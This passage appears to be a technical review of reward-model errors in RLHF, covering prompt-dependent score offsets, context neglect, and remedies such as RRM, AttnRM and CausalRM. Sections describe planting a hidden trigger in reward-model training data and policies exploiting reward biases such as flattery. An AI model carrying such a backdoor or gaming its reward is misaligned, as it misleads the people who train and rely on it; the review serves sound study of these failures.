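Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well reward models filter a pool of responses. They used 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, all rated by people for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that the reward model scored highest, or 454 responses. The average human rating of these responses was 3.20 to 3.33, depending on which of six reward models they used. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73.

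The researchers then had two small language models write twelve extra responses per prompt, and subtracted the average score of those twelve from the score of each original response. This cancels any offset that depends only on the prompt, without changing the ranking of responses to the same prompt. If the differences between prompts were only error, the selection should have improved, but it got worse for all six models.

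| Reward model | Share of the selection replaced | Average rating of responses that left | Average rating of responses that replaced them | Change in the selection's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| URM | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| Tulu 3 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
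| DPA | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

The loss equals the share replaced multiplied by the difference in rating. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the loss was 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33 points, which cut its advantage over random selection from about 0.45 points to 0.11.

This happens because some prompts have better responses than others, and a prompt's average score partly reflects this. A simple request may get four good answers and a confusing one four bad answers. Subtracting the average gives both groups the same average score, so the best of the bad answers can displace a good one. After the subtraction, the selection included 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated.

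This useful information seems to depend on the prompt. Across HelpSteer prompts, the models' average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

But the experiment doesn't show that score levels are free of error. A prompt's average includes both the arbitrary offset and real differences in quality, and subtracting the average removes both. On HelpSteer, losing the information about quality hurt the selections more than removing the offset helped. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated that taking more responses from some prompts and fewer from others, while keeping each model's ranking within every prompt, could improve the original selections by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would add only 0.035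 to 0.055. So choosing from the wrong prompts accounts for most of the shortfall, although some of it is probably noise, because only one person rated each response.

The results were similar on IFEval, which automatically checks whether responses follow instructions. Removing the averages lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. On news summaries, selection got worse for five of the six models, but clearly worse for only four.

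The balance could be different on HelpSteer2, where human ratings hardly vary between prompts, so there is little real variation for score levels to reflect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski didn't repeat the subtraction test there, but they did try a fixed cut-off. A cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35% of the other half. But for five of the six models, it kept 46 to 60% of HelpSteer2, so a score that is high in one dataset may be ordinary in another.

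### Can training make score levels more useful?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings in three ways. One version learned the correct average rating for each prompt, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and the third learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with correct averages selected responses rated 0.11 to 0.12 points higher than those selected by the other two.

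The shuffled version is a good control because its training differed from that of the version with correct averages only in which prompt each average belonged to. The version without averages ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better than the one with correct averages, at 76.1% against 75.3%. Developers who chose by pairwise accuracy would therefore have picked the worse model for filtering.

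It's unclear whether better filtering leads to a better policy. In a small comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered training data twice, once using the original scores and once using the scores with the averages removed. The two selections had about 46% of their data in common. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Neither policy did better than the other when two language models judged them.

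This is weak evidence that the choice of filter doesn't matter. Both policies won only 50 to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from, so the training had hardly any measurable benefit. For one version of the training, the judges chose the same response in both presentation orders on only 8 to 27% of prompts. A test this noisy could easily miss a real difference, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say it establishes neither a difference nor equivalence.

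### Contrast Instructions

Some earlier evidence suggests that a reward model's handling of relevant context does affect the policy. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of similar instructions with different correct responses. For example, one instruction asks what RAM stands for in computing and the other asks about ROM. If A is the right response to instruction x and B is the right response to instruction x′, the test has two measures:

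- Response consistency is the share of cases where r(x, A) > r(x, B).
- Instruction consistency is the share of cases where r(x, A) > r(x′, A).

Shen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward models on four datasets, covering technical questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases. On ordinary preference pairs, they chose the right response 75.6% of the time on average. On Contrast Instructions, the models scored 53.6% for response consistency and 49.4% for instruction consistency. Guessing would give 50%. Three of the researchers, voting by majority on 100 examples, scored 82.8% and 81.7% on the same two measures.

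The response consistency result is good evidence of context neglect, because each response is right for one of the two instructions and only the context shows which response is right. Instruction consistency is harder to interpret, because scores under each instruction include an arbitrary offset, and these offsets can decide the result.

Newer models probably do better on instruction consistency, because they scored well on Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's related-prompt test, which is similar. However, the prompts in that test may have been easier to tell apart.

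### A more consistent reward model and its chatbot

Shen and colleagues then used PPO to train two chatbots on questions from the Stack Exchange websites, one with the standard reward model and one with a reward model given extra training on contrasting instructions. The extra training raised the reward model's response consistency on this dataset from 50.1% to 60.9% and its instruction consistency from 48.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, from 67.3% to 67.9%.

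| Measure | Chatbot trained with the standard reward model | Chatbot trained with the more consistent one |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people (26.7% unsure) | 31.1% | 42.2% |
| Responses people found acceptable | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Usefulness, rated by people | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Relevance, rated by people | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Factuality, rated by people | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Single-turn score on MT-Bench, out of 10 | 3.44 | 3.89 |
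| Multi-turn score on MT-Bench, out of 10 | 2.39 | 3.18 |

GPT-4 graded the answers to MT-Bench, a set of difficult questions. The gain was largest on the multi-turn questions, where earlier context matters most. Relevance hardly changed, perhaps because both chatbots already stayed on topic, but people noticed a difference in usefulness.

Shen and colleagues conclude that inconsistency in the reward model carries over to the chatbot trained on it. Their results fit that explanation, but the more consistent reward model also had additional training data, which may have helped in other ways. They trained only one chatbot with each reward model, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gap between the chatbots. The experiment also concerns context neglect, which is a different error from responding to irrelevant context. A reward model that distinguishes RAM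 from ROM could still change its ranking after an unrelated chat about football.

### A planted error

The most direct evidence on irrelevant context comes from an auditing method for detecting whether a company has trained a model on private documents. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) put a rare marker into the documents in about 1% of the training examples. For those examples, they biased the feedback in favour of responses with an odd pattern, such as a short series of emojis.

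The reward model learned to associate the marker with the pattern, even though the marker has no bearing on answer quality. On a question-answering dataset, the model scored responses containing the pattern 0.48 points higher when the document had the marker. On meeting summaries, the difference was 0.53 points.

The error also reached the policies, but only weakly. On new documents, the marker raised the log-probability of the pattern by about 0.08 for question answering and 0.12 for meeting summaries, making the pattern about 8% and 13% more likely. This change is too small to notice in a single conversation. Each dataset had 100 policies, half of them trained with the documents. The change was enough to identify 67% of that half for question answering and 60% for meeting summaries, at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. PPO and GRPO did not differ significantly.

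Chen and colleagues divide the policy's change by the reward model's and conclude that about 17 to 23% of the bias gets through. The percentage isn't meaningful, because one number is in log-probability and the other in reward points. The conversion between them depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. If training on the raw scores ran to its optimum, the resulting policy π would satisfy:

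log [π(A) / π(B)] = log [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] + [r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / β

With β at 0.2, raising the margin by 0.48 would raise the log odds by 2.4 at the optimum, far more than the measured change. Training usually stops well before that point, and the policy has few chances to learn from a marker that appears in only 1% of examples. With longer training or a weaker penalty, the policy could therefore learn more of the bias, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally weakens such errors.

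The 0.48 measures the change in one response's score, so some of it may also be a common shift, which training would largely cancel. However, Chen and colleagues balanced the feedback so that examples with and without the marker had similar average rewards, which makes a large common shift less likely.

The planted marker is a clearer signal than most irrelevant context, because the biased feedback rewarded the same pattern each time and an instruction in the query linked the marker to that pattern. Ordinary small talk comes with neither consistent feedback nor such an instruction. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn from a spurious sensitivity, but not how often this happens in normal training.

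None of these experiments tests whether a sensitivity that arises naturally in an ordinary reward model carries over to the policy. One test would be to use the same reward model to train two policies on the same conversations, all of which contain an unrelated remark. The reward model's input would include the remark when it scores the first policy's responses and omit it when it scores the second's. If the remark then consistently changed the first policy's answers more than the second's across several training runs, the difference would have to come from the reward.

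## What reduces the errors, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by changing the training data, the order of the data, the loss, or the trained model's hidden states. Most methods raise accuracy on some benchmark, usually by 2 to 10 percentage points. However, they mainly target context neglect or biases in the responses, and few experiments test whether adding irrelevant context still changes the resulting reward model's ranking.

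### Adding responses from other prompts

Liu and colleagues base their method, RRM (robust reward model), on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In their graph, the prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal S, which is how much better one response answers the prompt. The two responses alone determine an artifact A, such as a difference in length or formatting. S should affect the preference label, but A may affect it too.

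Ordinary preference data can't always answer that question, because S and A may rise and fall together. RRM weakens this link by mixing responses from different prompts:

1. Take a prompt with its preferred and rejected responses, and add the four responses from two other random examples.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own responses with each of the four foreign ones. The prompt's own response always wins, even if people rejected it in the original comparison. This makes eight pairs.
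3. Pair the foreign responses with one another and label all six pairs as ties.
4. Run an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs, and keep those where its predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the target (1 or 0 for a win, 0.5 for a tie).
5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the ones kept in step 4.

The original dataset had 700,000 pairs and the final one had 2.4 million.

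Mixing makes length a much weaker clue to which response is preferred. Suppose the preferred response is longer in 80% of the original pairs. In the mixed pairs, the prompt's own responses and the foreign ones come from the same pool, so the preferred response is longer only about half the time. Across one original pair and its eight mixed pairs, it is longer in (0.8 + 8 × 0.5) / 9 = 53% of cases, before the filtering in step 4. The ties further discourage the model from relying on length, since the loss rises if it scores one foreign response above another because of length.

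The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models built on Gemma 2 9B. These models take both responses as input together.

| Area | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding. That could explain why RRM didn't help with reasoning, but not why accuracy fell by four points.

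They also trained two policies with DPO, using each reward model to label the training pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's, RRM raised the length-corrected win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% and shortened the average answer from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. On the second turn of MT-Bench conversations, the score rose from 6.33 to 7.87 out of 10. Leaving out the ties made little difference to the AlpacaEval result and raised the second-turn score to 8.21, so most of the benefit came from the other mixed pairs.

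RRM trains the model to detect whether a response fits its prompt. But a model could judge most of the mixed pairs correctly just by scoring on-topic responses higher, so they do little to teach it to use a detail in the context to choose between two on-topic responses. Shen and colleagues address that problem more directly by adding contrasting instructions to their training data, such as questions about RAM and ROM. Neither method adds irrelevant remarks to a conversation, so neither directly trains a model to ignore a chat about football.

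### Choosing which pairs to train on

Mao and colleagues keep the prompts and labels as they are and change which pairs the model trains on at each step. They split the margin into two parts:

margin(x, A, B) = prompt-related part(x, A, B) + prompt-free part(A, B)

The prompt-free part is the preference that the model would have whatever the prompt. To find it, they look for the number d that, once subtracted from every margin, leaves the model with no preference on average:

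average over prompts of sigmoid(margin(x, A, B) − d) = 0.5

Suppose a model's margins for one pair of responses are 2, 1, 1 and 0 under four equally weighted prompts, and its scores always lie between −2 and 2. The margin must then be between −4 and 4. The average in the formula falls as d rises, so a binary search can find d by repeatedly halving that range.

| Value of d | Average probability of preferring A | Next step |
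|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | Search the upper half |
| 2 | 0.29 | Search the lower half |
| 1 | 0.50 | Stop |

The prompt-free part is 1. If the pair's own prompt gave the margin of 2, half of that margin came from the responses alone.

Averaging raw scores would be simpler but could mislead. Suppose response A scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while B scores 0 on that prompt and 1 on the rest. A has a far higher average, although B scores higher on 99.9% of prompts. Scores under different prompts also have different arbitrary offsets. Using probabilities instead limits the influence of any one prompt.

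During training, Mao and colleagues take the prompt-free part of the reward for each response in a sampled pair, and subtract the rejected response's value from the preferred one's. They train on pairs where this difference is low or negative and put the rest back for later. A high difference means the model already scores the preferred response higher for reasons unrelated to the prompt, so more training on that pair could strengthen the bias. The cut-off adapts as the model changes. DynaCF uses its sensitivity score similarly, but gives unstable pairs less weight instead of postponing them.

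They compared this with ordinary training and RRM on the same 300,000 preference pairs.

| Measure | Ordinary training | RRM | Data ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| RewardBench average, Mistral 7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| RewardBench reasoning, Llama 3 8B | 78% | 82% | 89% |
| MT-Bench second turn, out of 10 | 6.51 | 7.46 | 8.03 |

The MT-Bench row is for DPO policies whose reward models were trained on SHP instead. Here RRM improved reasoning accuracy, so the loss in its original experiment may depend on the base model or the training setup. The gains from data ordering are large and persisted across three random seeds.

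One of the experiments varies the context, but it is less informative than it looks. Mao and colleagues copied half of the pairs in SHP, added a request for the longest or shortest possible response, and reversed the label so that the response of the requested length won. Ordinary training averaged 46.4% on RewardBench with the combined data and 52.0% with the original pairs alone. Data ordering brought the average back to 51.6% by giving priority to the original pairs. RewardBench doesn't test whether a model follows requests about length, so the recovered accuracy could come from learning less about the added requests.

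The split also assumes that the two parts add up, which may not be true of every reward model, so Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part as a score. A preference that doesn't depend on the prompt isn't always a bias, since a clear answer is better than a garbled one under almost any prompt. Their method at least postpones pairs with such preferences rather than deleting them. The main practical drawback is the extra computation, because the model has to score each pair under several prompts.

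### Penalising differences between paraphrases

In *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues change the loss. They use HelpSteer2's human ratings and have Llama 3 70B paraphrase each response. If s is the human rating of response y, and y′ is the paraphrase, the loss is:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term pushes the model's score towards the human rating, and the second penalises any difference between its scores for the original and the paraphrase. The weight on the second term, α, is 10. If the human rating is 3.0 and the model scores the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.6, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 3.6. Training would therefore mostly push the two scores together.

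The table compares this model with an ordinary one on the original RewardBench pairs and on the edited versions in reWordBench.

| Area | Original pairs, ordinary model | Original pairs, with penalty | Edited pairs, ordinary model | Edited pairs, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
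| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

In the two chat areas, the penalty roughly halved the loss of accuracy caused by the edits, but it lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every area, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues give more weight to the edited pairs, because a model can do well on the originals by exploiting quirks of the benchmark. This argument is fair for the mathematics questions, whose formatting reveals the correct answer. But on safety questions the penalised model was less accurate on both the original and edited pairs, perhaps because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples.

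The extra data explains only part of the improvement. A control model was trained with each paraphrase as another example, given the same rating as the original. The edits lowered its accuracy on Chat by 12.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the ordinary model and 7.9 for the model with the penalty.

This method paraphrases only the responses; paraphrasing prompts worked less well in preliminary experiments. Even so, a stronger penalty made the model less sensitive to text inserted before the prompt, a kind of edit not used in training. This is some of the best evidence that a training method can reduce spurious sensitivity to context. However, the inserted text was a copy of the better response with an instruction to ignore it, so the result may not extend to small talk.

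The penalty also covers more than it needs to. A common shift does no harm to rankings, yet a penalty on scores would discourage it. To target irrelevant context alone, developers could penalise changes in the margin between an original context x and an edited one x′:

α([r(x, A) − r(x, B)] − [r(x′, A) − r(x′, B)])²

A common shift cancels out of this formula. None of the methods described here trains a reward model with it.

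When Wu and colleagues used their penalised reward model to select responses or train on them, a Llama 3 70B judge preferred the results to those obtained with an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of cases.

### Directing attention to relevant text

Dou and colleagues blame context neglect on how little attention their reward model gives to the context, although attention maps alone are weak evidence of that. Their remedy, AttnRM, trains the model to attend more to the relevant parts:

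1. Divide each context of more than 300 tokens into ten equal segments.
2. Ask a language model whether each segment is relevant to judging the responses.
3. For each token in the relevant segments, calculate q · kᵢ / √d, the comparison between the final token's query and that token's key. The average over tokens and layers is the attention strength.
4. Calculate how widely the tokens' values are spread around that average. This is the attention disparity.
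5. Add both to the usual preference loss, averaged over the two responses:

loss = preference loss − 0.5 × strength + 0.2 × disparity

Without the disparity term, the model could increase the average by relying on a few tokens that happen to be useful in the training set.

The strength term has a weakness because it uses the raw comparisons, not the attention weights calculated from them. Adding the same amount to the comparisons for every token in the input leaves all the weights unchanged, so a model could in principle increase its strength without attending more to the context. Dou and colleagues report that attention to the context did increase after training, so the model doesn't seem to have done this.

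AttnRM was trained on HH-RLHF and tested on four other sets of preference pairs. Average accuracy rose from 58.80% to 60.74%, with gains of 1.6 to 2.4 points on each set. WARM, a general technique that averages the weights of several reward models and does not specifically address context, reached 60.05%, so a large part of AttnRM's gain is available without training attention. Combining the two methods gave 60.90%.

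Comparing the trained policies gives stronger evidence. The table shows how often responses from a policy trained with AttnRM beat those from a policy trained with the ordinary reward model.

| Task | AttnRM wins | Tie | AttnRM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| Helpfulness | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 62% | 9% | 29% |

The share of wins was largest for summaries. We would expect this if AttnRM makes better use of context, because judging a summary properly requires the original text.

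Dou and colleagues removed parts of AttnRM one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The win rates below are against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and leave out ties. "Familiar" prompts come from HH-RLHF and "new" ones from other datasets.

| Version | Familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No strength term | 54.7% | 54.1% |
| No disparity term | 56.1% | 62.0% |
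| Whole context treated as relevant | 57.5% | 62.8% |
| Relevance judged by Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 62.8% |
| Relevance judged by GPT-4o | 63.8% | 65.1% |

The underlying percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons per result. Removing ties leaves roughly 70 to 120, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The full version probably beats the ordinary model, but the order of the other versions is uncertain.

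Dou and colleagues illustrate the intended effect with some hand-edited conversations. In one about switching to a plant-based diet, the response recommends meal prepping and new recipes. When they changed the conversation so that the user asked about reducing their environmental impact instead, the response's score fell only from 3.06 to 2.91 under the ordinary model, but from 2.89 to 1.57 under AttnRM. The drop is in the right direction, but because the example gives scores for only one response, not the margin between two, part of the drop could be a shift that would lower other responses' scores equally.

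The attention terms could also reduce spurious sensitivity, since more attention to relevant segments leaves less for everything else. The accuracy and win rates don't test this, because they were measured on ordinary conversations without added distractions.

### Separating features inside the model

Some methods are designed to separate useful information from spurious information within the hidden state. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CausalRM, which converts the hidden state into two shorter lists of numbers, one intended for causal factors and the other for non-causal ones. It calculates the score from the causal list alone. A second output layer learns to predict preferences from the non-causal list, while the rest of the network learns to make that prediction fail. Another network reconstructs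 the original hidden state from both lists, which stops the model from discarding information.

On HH-RLHF, CausalRM raised agreement with the labels from 70.6% to 72.3%, and on other dialogue datasets from 59.7% to 62.3%. Yang and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test set, they added it to preferred and rejected responses equally often. Compared with clean training, the artifact lowered accuracy on HH-RLHF by 11.4 points for the ordinary model and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

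It isn't obvious why the method works so well. The phrase predicts the label in that training data, and nothing in the objective identifies which predictive features are causal. Removing predictive information from the non-causal list could even push the phrase into the causal one. CausalRM also limits how much information the causal list can hold, which may help, but an earlier method that relies on such a limit still lost 4.0 points. All of these tests concern features of the responses, and Yang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

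*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects the policy's training instead. The researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. For pairs where the difference shouldn't affect the answer, the policy responds to both prompts. Fixed rules then swap the demographic words in one set of responses so that the reward model can score both sets under the same prompt, which cancels the arbitrary offset in its scores for each prompt. The training adjusts the rewards to shrink the gap between the two sets' average scores.

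This method received the highest scores from language models that judged whether the advice, tone and assumptions stayed the same across demographic groups. Ordinary GRPO received the lowest scores on every criterion. All the methods in the study improved helpfulness by similar amounts, but none kept the policy as consistent as it had been before reinforcement learning.

The study also gives some evidence that a reward model's natural sensitivities can carry over to the policy. Before reinforcement learning, the reward model gave similar scores to the policy's answers for one group and its reworded answers for the other. After ordinary GRPO, it preferred the answers written for the group named in the prompt. The researchers conclude that the policy learned to answer each group the way the reward model favoured for that group. But they didn't compare this policy with one trained on an insensitive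 reward model, so they can't say how much of the difference the reward model's sensitivity caused.

### Correcting a finished reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* proposes two corrections that use sparse autoencoder features and don't require retraining the reward model.

The simpler one, feature steering, begins with examples that the researchers have edited without changing which response is better. They find the features whose activations rise most after the edits, and suppress them whenever the reward model scores a response. If feature j has activation zⱼ and adds the direction wⱼ to the hidden state, the corrected state is:

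corrected state = reconstructed state + sum over suppressed features of (η − 1)zⱼwⱼ

Setting η to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to −1 reverses it. This suppresses the same features for every input, which may be too crude if the right correction varies between inputs. Residual correction therefore trains a small extra component that adjusts the reward based on which features are active.

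*Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that both methods substantially reduce wrong rankings on tests of harmlessness and hallucination and largely preserve performance on unedited inputs. The only edit that changes the context is the cue planted in a poisoned reward model. This cue is irrelevant, but it may leave a much clearer trace in the hidden state than an ordinary remark.

Steering also requires examples of the problem in advance. If a harmful edit activates features that aren't on the list, steering leaves them active. A feature that is misleading in one conversation may also be useful in another. For instance, suppressing a feature that responds to warnings could help when the warning is irrelevant padding, but not when the user has asked about the risks of a drug. Mechanistic reward shaping, from *One Bias After Another*, is another correction that developers can apply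 without retraining the reward model.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main target | What it needs | Evidence from changes to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Context neglect and biases in the responses | The existing preference data | Indirect, from benchmarks and policies |
| Data ordering | Context neglect and biases in the responses | The existing data, with each pair scored under several prompts | One test with length requests, which doesn't check whether the model follows them |
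| Paraphrase penalty | Sensitivity to wording | Automatic paraphrases of responses | Smaller losses when text is inserted before the prompt |
| AttnRM | Context neglect | Relevance labels from a language model | A few edited conversations, and a large gain on summaries |
| CausalRM | Biases in the responses | The existing preference data | None |
| Counterfactual invariance training | Effects of race and gender on the policy | Matched prompts with relevance labels | Direct, but for the policy and not the reward model |
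| Sparse autoencoder corrections | Flips caused by known kinds of edit | An autoencoder and examples of the edits | A planted cue only |

The sizes of the improvements can't be compared across rows because the studies used different base models, training data and tests. Of the methods in the table, only RRM and data ordering have been compared directly, in the paper that introduced data ordering.

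### When training removes too much

Training a model to ignore a change in context is safe only if the change is irrelevant. Suppose developers adapted Kumar and colleagues' remedy for prefix bias by adding a random user remark to each of 10,000 conversations and keeping the original labels. If 5% of the remarks would have changed people's preference, 500 labels would be wrong, and each would teach the model to ignore context that matters.

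A stability test would not reveal this mistake, but a test could reveal it by using pairs where the context should reverse the preference, such as those in Reasonable Preference Reversal.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* tries to avoid the problem by sorting prompts into three groups: those where the demographic detail shouldn't affect the answer, those where it should, and those where either is acceptable. It applies the correction only to the first group. Training on a mixture of all three groups did not lower the quality of answers that should depend on the detail. The result is encouraging, but the method relies on labels that the paper itself calls contestable.

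### When the relevance labels are wrong

Labelling relevance by hand is slow, so AttnRM uses a language model instead. If most of the context is irrelevant, even an accurate model can be wrong about many of the segments it marks as relevant. Suppose two of the ten segments in a conversation are relevant, and the model marks 90% of relevant segments and 10% of irrelevant ones as relevant. On average, it will mark 1.8 relevant segments and 0.8 irrelevant ones. About 31% of the segments that AttnRM learns to attend to would then be irrelevant.

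Missing a relevant segment can be worse than marking an irrelevant one as relevant. If the labelling model misses the one sentence in which the user mentions an allergy, AttnRM will learn to attend to other parts of the conversation. Dou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against a small amount of labelled data. The labelling model sees the full conversation but labels each segment separately, which may work poorly for details that matter only in combination, such as a liking for spicy food and a toddler coming to dinner.

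### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias from a reward model can lead the policy to exploit a different one. Suppose a reward model gives an undeserved bonus of 0.5 for bullet points and 0.4 for flattery, and a policy can add only one of them without straying too far from its starting point. The policy will learn to add bullet points. If developers remove that bonus, the policy will learn to flatter instead, and its undeserved reward will fall only from 0.5 to 0.4. Lamparth and colleagues (2026) call this problem reward bias substitution.

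One method in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* scored each response under both versions of the prompt and averaged the scores, so that a response favoured under only one version would lose some of its advantage. The policy produced fewer stereotypes, but it began adding whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about race or gender. The researchers suspect that this commentary scored well under both prompts, in which case averaging would not have discouraged it.

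Another method in the same study trained the policy to predict similar next words for both versions. The trained policy did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests of bias but inserted short demographic phrases into open-ended answers. The researchers found this only by examining its full responses, which a test of the reward model's rankings would not have included.
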